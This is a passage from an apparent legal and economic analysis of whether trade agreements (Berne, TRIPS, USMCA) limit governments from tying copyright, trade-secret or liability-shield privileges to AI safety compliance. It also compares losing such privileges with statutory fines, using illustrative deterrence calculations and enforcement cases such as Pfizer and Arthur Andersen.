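In the WTO's *China* (2009), China relied mainly on Article 17 of the Berne Convention, which preserves a government's right "to permit, to control, or to prohibit" the circulation of any work. The panel accepted that this allows a government to censor a work, but not to remove its copyright. Copyright lets an owner stop other people from copying a work, and China could not explain why banning a film required taking that power away from the studio, since the government could keep the film out of cinemas while the studio sued pirates.

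China also argued that a banned work kept its "copyright" and lost only "copyright protection", meaning the owner's ability to enforce the right. The panel rejected this distinction. It added that even if the distinction were sound, China would be violating Article 41.1 of TRIPS. That article requires members to provide effective procedures against infringement, and the owner of a banned work could file a lawsuit but couldn't possibly win it.

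China finally argued that the rule had almost no practical effect. The panel replied that a potential effect on foreign works was enough. A country could therefore challenge an AI certification rule before any author had lost a case because of it.

The panel upheld the United States' claim of a violation for works that had failed review and for passages that censors had cut, but not for works still awaiting review or never submitted. China had shown, for example, that officials penalized a shop in Xiamen for selling pirated copies of *Shrek 2* before the censors had approved the genuine version. The panel gave this evidence little weight because the penalty was part of a special campaign, but the text of China's law did not prove the American claim about unreviewed works.

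The WTO adopted the ruling on March 20, 2009 (USTR, *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel Report in China*, 2009). China's legislature removed the clause that denied protection on February 26, 2010 (Faegre Drinker, *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China 2010 Revision*), and China reported the change to the WTO on March 19 (Mara, *China Tells WTO*, 2010). China kept its censorship system, which the United States had not challenged.

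### Would a certification rule for AI outputs survive?

If Congress denied copyright to anything made with an uncertified AI model, a Canadian illustrator who generated a rough image with such a model and then repainted most of it would get no protection. Berne requires the United States to protect at least the illustrator's contribution, because the finished picture has a human author. China's rule also denied protection completely, but the American rule would arguably be harder to defend, because the picture itself might be harmless and the illustrator had no control over how the developer tested its model.

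Berne also bans formalities. A country may not make foreign authors complete an administrative step, such as registering a work or printing a copyright notice on it, before they can enjoy or exercise their rights. US law once required such a notice, and authors who left it off could lose their copyright. Congress dropped the requirement when the United States joined Berne in 1989.

The United States argued that passing China's content review was a forbidden formality. China answered that a formality is something an author must do before copyright exists, whereas its law took protection away later. Australia and Canada broadly supported the American reading, while Brazil preferred a narrower one limited to steps such as registering a work or depositing a copy. The panel did not decide the question because it had already ruled against China's law on other grounds.

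Certifying a model is an unusual formality because the developer does it, not the author. The United States could argue that the rule only defines which works qualify, much as Berne lets countries require that a work be written down or recorded. But that would contradict its own position in the China case, where it said that government approval could not be a condition for copyright. Even if it won, it would still have to explain why it was denying all protection to works that Berne covers.

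Congress has more freedom with American works, because Berne leaves their protection in the United States to US law. That is why Congress can require owners of American works to register before suing. It could also limit a certification rule to American works, but a studio in Los Angeles would lose its US copyright while a studio in Toronto kept its US copyright in similar work made with the same model. The Los Angeles studio could still enforce its rights in France, since Berne makes protection abroad independent of protection at home.

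Berne probably doesn't require countries to protect an image that a machine made with no human author. The convention doesn't define "author", but it measures the length of copyright from the author's death, which makes little sense for a machine. If Berne doesn't cover such an image, its ban on formalities and the panel's reasoning about China don't apply either. Britain could then probably limit its 50-year right to the outputs of certified models.

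The agreements therefore leave governments free to impose conditions mainly where there is little or no copyright to withdraw. In the United States, denying copyright to the purely AI-generated parts of a work would change nothing, because those parts already have none. If Allen wins, there will be more copyright to withdraw. But he can win only by persuading the courts that a person who writes detailed prompts is an author, and an image with a human author is much more likely to fall under Berne.

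AI-generated music may be an exception. TRIPS separately protects the producers of sound recordings, and a producer doesn't have to be an author. A country that denied all protection to recordings made with uncertified models might violate that rule even if no human composed the music. The China panel did not decide this question, because the United States never firmly alleged that China's law applied to recordings.

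A government could instead create a new right and attach conditions from the start. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted protection for computer-generated works to depend on disclosing the works used to make them. Others suggested a term of two to ten years. A short-term right for the outputs of certified models would combine these ideas, and authors who used uncertified models would keep the rights they have now. The objection is that copyright exists to encourage people to create things, and AI already produces pictures and text at very low cost. The public would give up free use of this material to reward safety testing that the government could pay for or require directly.

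### Trade secrets under TRIPS

Article 39 of TRIPS requires members to let companies prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", which includes breach of contract and breach of confidence. The article's definition of a trade secret is close to the American one, so it should cover model weights and training methods that a developer keeps secret. The article contains no exception for companies that have broken safety rules.

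The China panel's reasoning about enforcement also applies to trade secrets, because TRIPS treats them as intellectual property. A law that left a foreign developer with its secrets but stopped it from suing a thief would probably violate the agreement. Withdrawing only money damages would still be a problem, since TRIPS requires that courts be able to order damages against someone who knowingly infringes a right. A milder rule that made a developer file an overdue safety report before suing is harder to judge. Berne's ban on formalities doesn't apply to trade secrets, but TRIPS forbids unwarranted delays in enforcement, so a requirement that the developer could meet in a few days would be safer than one that took a year.

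Article 39 says much less about what governments themselves may publish. A state agency that releases a document under a disclosure law isn't obviously engaging in a dishonest commercial practice. Only one paragraph deals with data that companies submit to governments, and it covers only undisclosed test data for the approval of new drugs and agricultural chemicals. Governments may disclose even that data if necessary to protect the public. California's AI disclosure laws therefore face a more serious challenge from the US Constitution than from TRIPS.

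TRIPS protects only the nationals of other member countries. Congress could suspend the trade secret rights of OpenAI or Anthropic without violating the agreement, but not those of Mistral, a French developer. Such a law would treat American companies worse than their foreign competitors, so it would probably have few supporters in Congress. Most of the leading developers are foreign to the European Union, so TRIPS would protect nearly all the companies that a similar European law was meant to influence.

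### Source code and online immunity in North America

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, has two digital rules that matter for conditional privileges. One of them, Article 19.16, bars each country from demanding the source code of software owned by a company from either of the other two, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Canada, for example, could not make OpenAI hand over its training code before letting Canadians use ChatGPT.

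The article does not specify whether it covers model weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. The agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem, and a developer could argue that the weights specify such a sequence. But the algorithm must be "expressed in" the source code, and weights are normally stored separately from it. Test results, incident reports and summaries of training data are clearly not source code, so a safety law that requires only those should not breach the article.

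Regulators and courts may still demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorized disclosure. A regulator investigating a dangerous failure could easily rely on this exception. A standing requirement for every developer to submit its code before each release is riskier, because the exception is limited to "specific" inquiries and proceedings. The exception also mentions only regulatory bodies and judicial authorities, so it may not cover a private certifier such as one of California's independent verification organizations.

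Conditional privileges have an advantage over licenses under Article 19.16, which forbids governments only from making access to code a condition of sale. If a country grants a liability shield only to developers that show an auditor their code, a developer can refuse and still sell its product. A government could therefore ask for more in exchange for a privilege than it could demand from everybody.

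Article 19.17 resembles Section 230. It bars the three countries from treating a service as the creator of other people's content when deciding who is liable for harm. Neither provision covers information that the service helped to create, so Article 19.17 probably doesn't protect a chatbot's answers.

A law that took immunity away from social networks with poor safety practices would be more likely to conflict with Article 19.17, though much would depend on the exceptions. The article does not affect intellectual property law or stop a country from enforcing its criminal law. Countries may also take measures necessary to protect public morals, and an annex names FOSTA, the US law on online sex trafficking, as one. A similar exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. That exception would fit a condition about child abuse images or help with weapons much better than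 it would fit a general duty to follow good industry practice.

A footnote to the rule also lets countries comply through existing legal doctrines as courts apply them, so they don't need a statute like Section 230. Canada has no such statute. If the United States repealed Section 230, it could argue that ordinary court rulings on who counts as a publisher would give services enough protection. This argument would be weaker if Congress expressly made services liable as publishers for what their users write.

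Neither agreement requires a country to shield AI developers from lawsuits over harm. A government can attach any conditions it likes to such a shield, although it could breach other trade rules if foreign developers had no fair chance to qualify.

### Security exceptions

Governments can sometimes set these obligations aside for national security. TRIPS lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as those involving the arms trade, war or another "emergency in international relations".

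A WTO panel applied this exception in 2020, after Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar. The Saudi authorities had effectively stopped beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue a pirate service called beoutQ, and had not prosecuted the pirates. The panel accepted that the crisis could justify keeping beIN away from Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute, which had too little to do with the crisis.

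An AI law that applied to developers from friendly countries would be hard to justify under this test. A general worry about accidents isn't an emergency in international relations. A government would have a better argument for an urgent measure against a developer linked to a hostile state.

The USMCA's exception is broader. It isn't limited to listed situations, and it lets each country take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long maintained that this judgment belongs to each government, not to a trade panel. A US administration could therefore defend almost any AI safety rule under this exception, but it would struggle to object if Canada or Mexico did the same.

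### Who can enforce the agreements

| Rule | Whom it protects | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|
| Berne Convention, through TRIPS | Authors of foreign works | Any WTO member |
| TRIPS Article 39 | Foreign owners of trade secrets | Any WTO member |
| USMCA Article 19.16 | Software owners from the other two countries | The US, Canada or Mexico |
| USMCA Article 19.17 | Online services and their users | The US, Canada or Mexico |

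AI developers can't bring cases under any of these rules. They must persuade a government to do it, and governments have other priorities. Canada and Mexico, for example, would gain little from a case that forced the United States to keep immunity for American social networks. Companies can't use the agreements in US courts either. Under a law passed by Congress, only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for conflicting with them, so a foreign developer could not use Article 39 to challenge a California disclosure law.

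A country that loses a WTO case can also block the ruling by appealing it, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. The exception is when the two sides have agreed on another way to handle appeals.

The United States has itself failed to comply with a copyright ruling. In 2000 a WTO panel found that it was violating TRIPS by letting many bars and restaurants play music from radio and television without paying royalties. Arbitrators put the cost to European rights holders at about €1.2 million a year. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years and never changed the law. If Congress wanted a certification rule badly enough, it could pay similar compensation, though the losses from denying copyright to many AI-assisted works could be far larger.

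Smaller countries face more risk, often from direct pressure rather than a formal trade case. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days, though no trade panel had ruled on it. A Canadian law that took legal privileges away from American AI developers could provoke the same response even if it complied with every trade agreement.

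### The 2026 review of the North American agreement

The three USMCA countries had until July 1, 2026 to decide whether to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The United States declined, citing the agreement's "shortcomings", which started a series of annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement remains in force until 2036, or longer if the countries extend it (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). The refusal did not change the agreement's text, so Articles 19.16 and 19.17 still bind the three governments.

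The two articles are less secure than they were, because each annual review gives the countries another chance to bargain over them. US policy on source code has already shifted once, in 2023, when the Biden administration stopped supporting similar rules in WTO talks on digital trade, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Any of the three countries can also leave the USMCA on six months' notice. Even then, the United States would keep similar commitments on source code and online services in a 2019 agreement with Japan, but that agreement has no panel procedure for enforcing them.

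## Losing a privilege compared with paying a fine

To avoid takings claims and trade disputes, a government can leave trade secrets and copyright alone and fine developers that break safety rules. It can adjust a fine to fit the violation and impose it before anybody gets hurt. But the largest fines in US state AI laws are tiny compared with the damages from a catastrophe, so losing a liability shield could be a far stronger threat. That threat is weaker if victims would struggle to win in court, if the developer couldn't pay them, or if officials would hesitate to take the shield away.

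### When does compliance pay?

A firm that cares only about money will comply with a rule if that costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it. Let C be the yearly cost of complying, q the chance that the government catches and fines a firm that doesn't, and F the fine. The firm complies when:

C < q × F

Legislators set F directly. Nobody sets the cost of losing a liability shield, which equals the damages the shield would have blocked. Let h be the yearly chance that the firm causes serious harm, w the chance that the victims would sue and win if there were no shield, and s the chance that the firm's violation costs it the shield. Let L be the damages and A the most the firm can pay. The firm complies when:

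C < h × w × s × (the smaller of L and A)

This adapts a formula from Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), where a firm weighs the cost of care against the chance of an accident, the chance of a lawsuit, and the smaller of the harm and its assets. The adapted version leaves out reputation and legal costs.

Suppose a developer can save $10 million a year by skipping safety tests. All the numbers in this table are invented:

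| Penalty | Calculation | Expected loss | Does it pay to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 20% × $1 million | $0.2 million | No |
| $100 million fine | 20% × $100 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Lost shield, $5 billion in damages | 1% × 50% × 80% × $5 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| Same, but victims would win only 10% of the time | 1% × 10% × 80% × $5 billion | $4 million | No |
| Same as the third row, but the firm can pay only $1 billion | 1% × 50% × 80% × $1 billion | $4 million | No |

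Internet access providers have been in the position of the fourth row since the Supreme Court's Cox ruling.

### Maximum fines and a leading developer's revenue

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek it (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois chose the same amounts as New York.

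Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger fines. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to match California more closely (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

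The European Union's maximum fines rise with a company's revenue. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The AI Act also has a higher maximum of 7% or €35 million, but it applies to prohibited uses of AI (DLA Piper (2025)), which have little to do with whether a developer tested a model properly.

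Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | How long Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
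| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's revenue | 11 days, at the previous year's rate |

Even the European fine, at 3% of annual revenue, fails to keep up with revenue when a company grows this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million, less than one day's revenue a year later.

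A developer may be less able to pay than its revenue suggests. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the same quarter. A developer could also commit several violations, and it might lose customers after a public enforcement action. But if the chance of getting caught is 20%, a $1 million fine deters only violations that save less than $200,000. To make the $10 million of testing worthwhile, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. The European maximum is high enough, but the Commission must consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted, so it may fine a company far less.

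### Differences in timing and proportion

A developer that refuses to give the Commission documents can be fined even if its model has never hurt anyone. But losing a liability shield costs a developer nothing until somebody has a claim against the company, which may be years after the violation. By then, the managers who skipped the safety tests may have left.

Checking compliance only after harm occurs saves money. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that regulators normally check compliance whether or not harm occurs, whereas courts look for negligence only after harm. If auditing a developer costs $2 million, auditing ten of them every year for a decade costs $200 million. If only one of them causes a serious accident in that time, a court has to examine only that one. But for harms so severe that a country must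 avoid even one, the audits are probably worth the money.

Fines also work better against firms that couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe that leads to a successful lawsuit is 1 in 1,000. Losing a liability shield then creates an expected yearly loss of $10 million only if the developer can pay $10 billion in damages. A regulator with a 20% chance of catching the violation can create the same expected loss with a $50 million fine, which far more companies can pay. Losing the shield deters a developer with $2 billion in assets no more when the potential harm is $100 billion than when it is $2 billion.

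Losing an exclusive right is also a poor match for the violation because the size of the penalty depends on what the right is worth to the developer. Suppose two developers each file a safety report ten days late, and both lose, for a year, the right to sue over stolen trade secrets. If that right is worth $100 million a year to one and $1 million to the other, the same mistake costs the first developer 100 times as much. A developer that publishes its model weights has fewer secrets to protect and could largely ignore the threat. Pediatric exclusivity is a reward rather than a penalty, but it has the same flaw because its value depends on a drug's sales.

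### Why regulation and liability work better together

Governments can use both safety rules and lawsuits. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, and it usually costs less to administer. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they cause, or when victims might not sue. Frontier AI developers know their models best, which favors liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than they own, and victims may struggle to trace a cyberattack or a biological weapon to a particular model, which favors regulation.

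De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, show how a fairly undemanding rule can make liability work properly. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause often doesn't profit from a small cut in safety, because the cut exposes it to liability and saves little. It can profit from a very large cut, because it saves a lot and bankruptcy limits its losses.

Suppose a developer has $500 million in assets, and an accident would cause several billion dollars of harm. If the developer takes full precautions, courts will find that it was careful, and it will owe nothing.

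| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of accident | Expected liability | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $20 million | 0.8% | None | $20 million |
| Slightly reduced | $18 million | 1% | $5 million | $23 million |
| Moderate | $12 million | 2% | $10 million | $22 million |
| Almost none | $2 million | 3% | $15 million | $17 million |

With liability alone, the developer takes almost no precautions. If a regulator requires at least the moderate level of precautions and enforces the rule, the cheapest remaining option is full precautions, so the developer goes well beyond the requirement.

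Fines can also be smaller when victims can sue. In this example, the developer then saves only $3 million overall by taking almost no precautions instead of full ones. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, any fine above $15 million is enough to deter it. If victims could never sue, the developer would save $10 million and the fine would have to exceed $50 million. California's $1 million maximum is too low in both cases.

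### What a full shield does to the reason to exceed the standard

If the government gives complete immunity to developers that take the moderate precautions, the developer spends $12 million and stops there, because spending more would bring no further legal protection. The chance of an accident is 2%, compared with 0.8% under the same rule without the immunity. This is better than the 3% chance under liability alone, and the developer would accept the bargain voluntarily because it saves $5 million. A full shield can therefore improve safety where there would otherwise be no regulation, but it does worse than an enforced rule that leaves lawsuits in place.

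A numerical example in Shavell's model suggests that the level of the regulator's standard matters a great deal. Firms can cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator cannot tell which are the most dangerous, so it must require them all to spend the same amount on care. If it relies on regulation alone, the best requirement is $86.12. If firms also face lawsuits, have $80,000 in assets and would be sued 90% of the time, the best requirement falls to $70. Only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm then need the rule, because the threat of lawsuits makes the rest spend more than $70.

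The most dangerous firm in this example spends about $89. If the law gave full immunity to every firm that spent $70, that firm would cut its spending to $70, and its chance of an accident would rise to about six and a half times its earlier level. A regulator that expected this could raise the requirement to $86.12, which would limit the increase in accident risk to about 30%. So legislators who want to offer a full shield need a much stricter standard than if victims could still sue. Most AI laws so far set minimum standards or let developers write their own, and neither is a good basis for a full shield.

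Lawsuits can also raise a standard that a whole industry has set too low. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. If following common practice had been enough to protect owners, they would have had no legal reason to buy a radio.

Uncertainty about what courts will require is another reason to combine rules with lawsuits. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, study firms that don't know how much care a court will demand. If a firm has almost no idea, it tends to spend too little on care, because spending a little more barely improves its chance of winning and it may get away with being careless. If it has a fairly good idea, it may spend too much to be safe from liability. A minimum safety rule helps in the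 first case but makes the second worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) comment on the article and add a mild assumption needed to complete the argument.

Frontier AI is probably in the first situation, because there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be. An earlier version of the paper by Kolstad and colleagues gives genetic engineering as an example of this uncertainty. It also concludes that a rule should usually require less than the ideal amount of care if firms can still be sued, as in Shavell's model. If complying with such a rule proved that a firm had been careful enough, firms would have no legal reason to do more than this deliberately low minimum.

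The best economic argument for a full shield is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage innovation, including innovation that would benefit society more than the firm. They conclude that compliance with a safety standard should block liability completely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. This supports Ball's case for a shield if the regulator can judge a firm's risks reasonably well in advance. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for frontier models, so their argument currently supports a reduced penalty better than complete immunity.

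### Granting a privilege or withdrawing one

If a shield is worth $20 million a year, a purely calculating firm should work as hard to earn it as to avoid losing it. But rewards and threats have different costs for everyone else. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argued in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013) that a threat costs little if everybody obeys, because nobody has to be punished, while a reward costs more the more people earn it. Victims bear the cost of a liability shield. If every developer earns a full shield, nobody harmed by a covered accident can recover damages from the developer, whereas if every developer obeys a rule backed by fines, the government collects nothing and victims can still sue.

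Rewards are more useful when the government doesn't know what to demand from each firm. A regulator could offer to pay for a difficult new test, and the developers that can run it most cheaply could come forward. A fine for not running it would punish developers for which the test makes no sense.

People may work harder to keep a benefit they already have than to earn the same benefit later, which would favor withdrawing a privilege. In an experiment with teachers near Chicago, Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2012) paid some teachers a bonus at the start of the school year and told them they would have to return money if their students did badly. Those students' math scores improved substantially, but scores did not clearly improve for students whose teachers would get the same bonus at the end of the year. Companies with lawyers and accountants may be less sensitive to the timing than individual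 teachers. Legislators would also have to give AI developers a general shield before they could threaten to withdraw it, and developers would then lobby to keep it unconditionally.

### Are harsh withdrawals carried out?

A huge penalty has little effect if companies don't expect to suffer it. In the first example, the developer had an 80% chance of losing the shield after a violation, and its expected loss was $20 million. If officials' reluctance to act cuts that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million and the developer skips the tests.

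The best-known example of this reluctance comes from the drug industry. US law excludes companies convicted of certain healthcare crimes from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs, which would be ruinous for a large drug company. In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle criminal and civil claims that it had illegally marketed the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. But only a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty, so the exclusion applied to it and Pfizer could keep selling to the programs. CNN reported in 2010 that the subsidiary was a shell company that had never sold a drug, and that it had already pleaded guilty in a kickback case two years earlier.

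Prosecutors had good reasons to spare Pfizer. If they had excluded it, patients would have been cut off from drugs they relied on and innocent employees would have lost their jobs. The threat of exclusion may also have helped prosecutors get a settlement as large as $2.3 billion. But that was only about 17 days of Pfizer's revenue in 2009, and a company that expects prosecutors to settle will treat the threat as a bargaining position.

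Something similar happens in government contracting, where an agency can debar a company, barring it from new federal contracts for a period. In December 2008 the German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty in a foreign bribery case and agreed to pay US authorities $800 million, but the Defense Logistics Agency decided that it was still a responsible contractor. Stevenson and Wagoner argue in *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011) that the government rarely debars large companies for foreign bribery because it depends on them. Lack of staff is another reason. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that six of the ten agencies it examined had few debarment cases and no dedicated staff to pursue them.

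The government sometimes acts against large companies. In November 2012 the EPA suspended BP from new federal contracts over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP kept its existing contracts, and the EPA lifted the suspension in March 2014 after BP agreed to outside monitoring of its ethics and safety. A temporary suspension that left existing contracts in place was evidently easier to impose than a complete ban.

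AI regulators could face the same dilemma. The Next Web reports that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. Doing so would hurt hospitals and businesses that had come to rely on the model. Withdrawing a liability shield should be easier, because customers can keep using the product. Officials might still hesitate if doing so exposed a major developer to damages that could bankrupt it.

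### Automatic and partial loss

If officials are reluctant to take a privilege away, the law can make the loss automatic, but this may only move the decision to an earlier stage. In Pfizer's case, exclusion was automatic after a conviction, so prosecutors avoided it by choosing which company to convict.

Automatic loss can also punish a company that turns out not to be guilty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was already losing clients when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation of Enron. The conviction barred it from auditing public companies, and the firm collapsed. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing remained of the firm.

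Automatic loss of a privilege works better when victims can trigger it themselves. Cox lost its copyright safe harbor in a lawsuit brought by a music company, which had no reason to protect Cox's business or its subscribers. Ohio's data-breach defense doesn't depend on an official's willingness to punish a company either, because the company must prove in court that it qualifies. A liability shield for AI developers could likewise require the developer to prove that it was in compliance at the time of the accident. The law should apply the loss to every related company that trained, controlled or sold the model, so that a developer cannot shift the blame to a shell company.

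Courts are more likely to impose the penalty if the developer loses only part of its protection. A developer that broke a safety rule could lose protection only for harm the violation made more likely, or only for the first $1 billion of damages. In the first example, a 90% chance of losing $1 billion of protection has an expected cost of $4.5 million, compared with $2.5 million for a 10% chance of losing all $5 billion. The partial loss is a stronger deterrent, but it would still be too weak to make the developer spend $10 million on tests. The government would also need a fine with an expected cost of at least $5.5 million. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, that means a fine of about $28 million.
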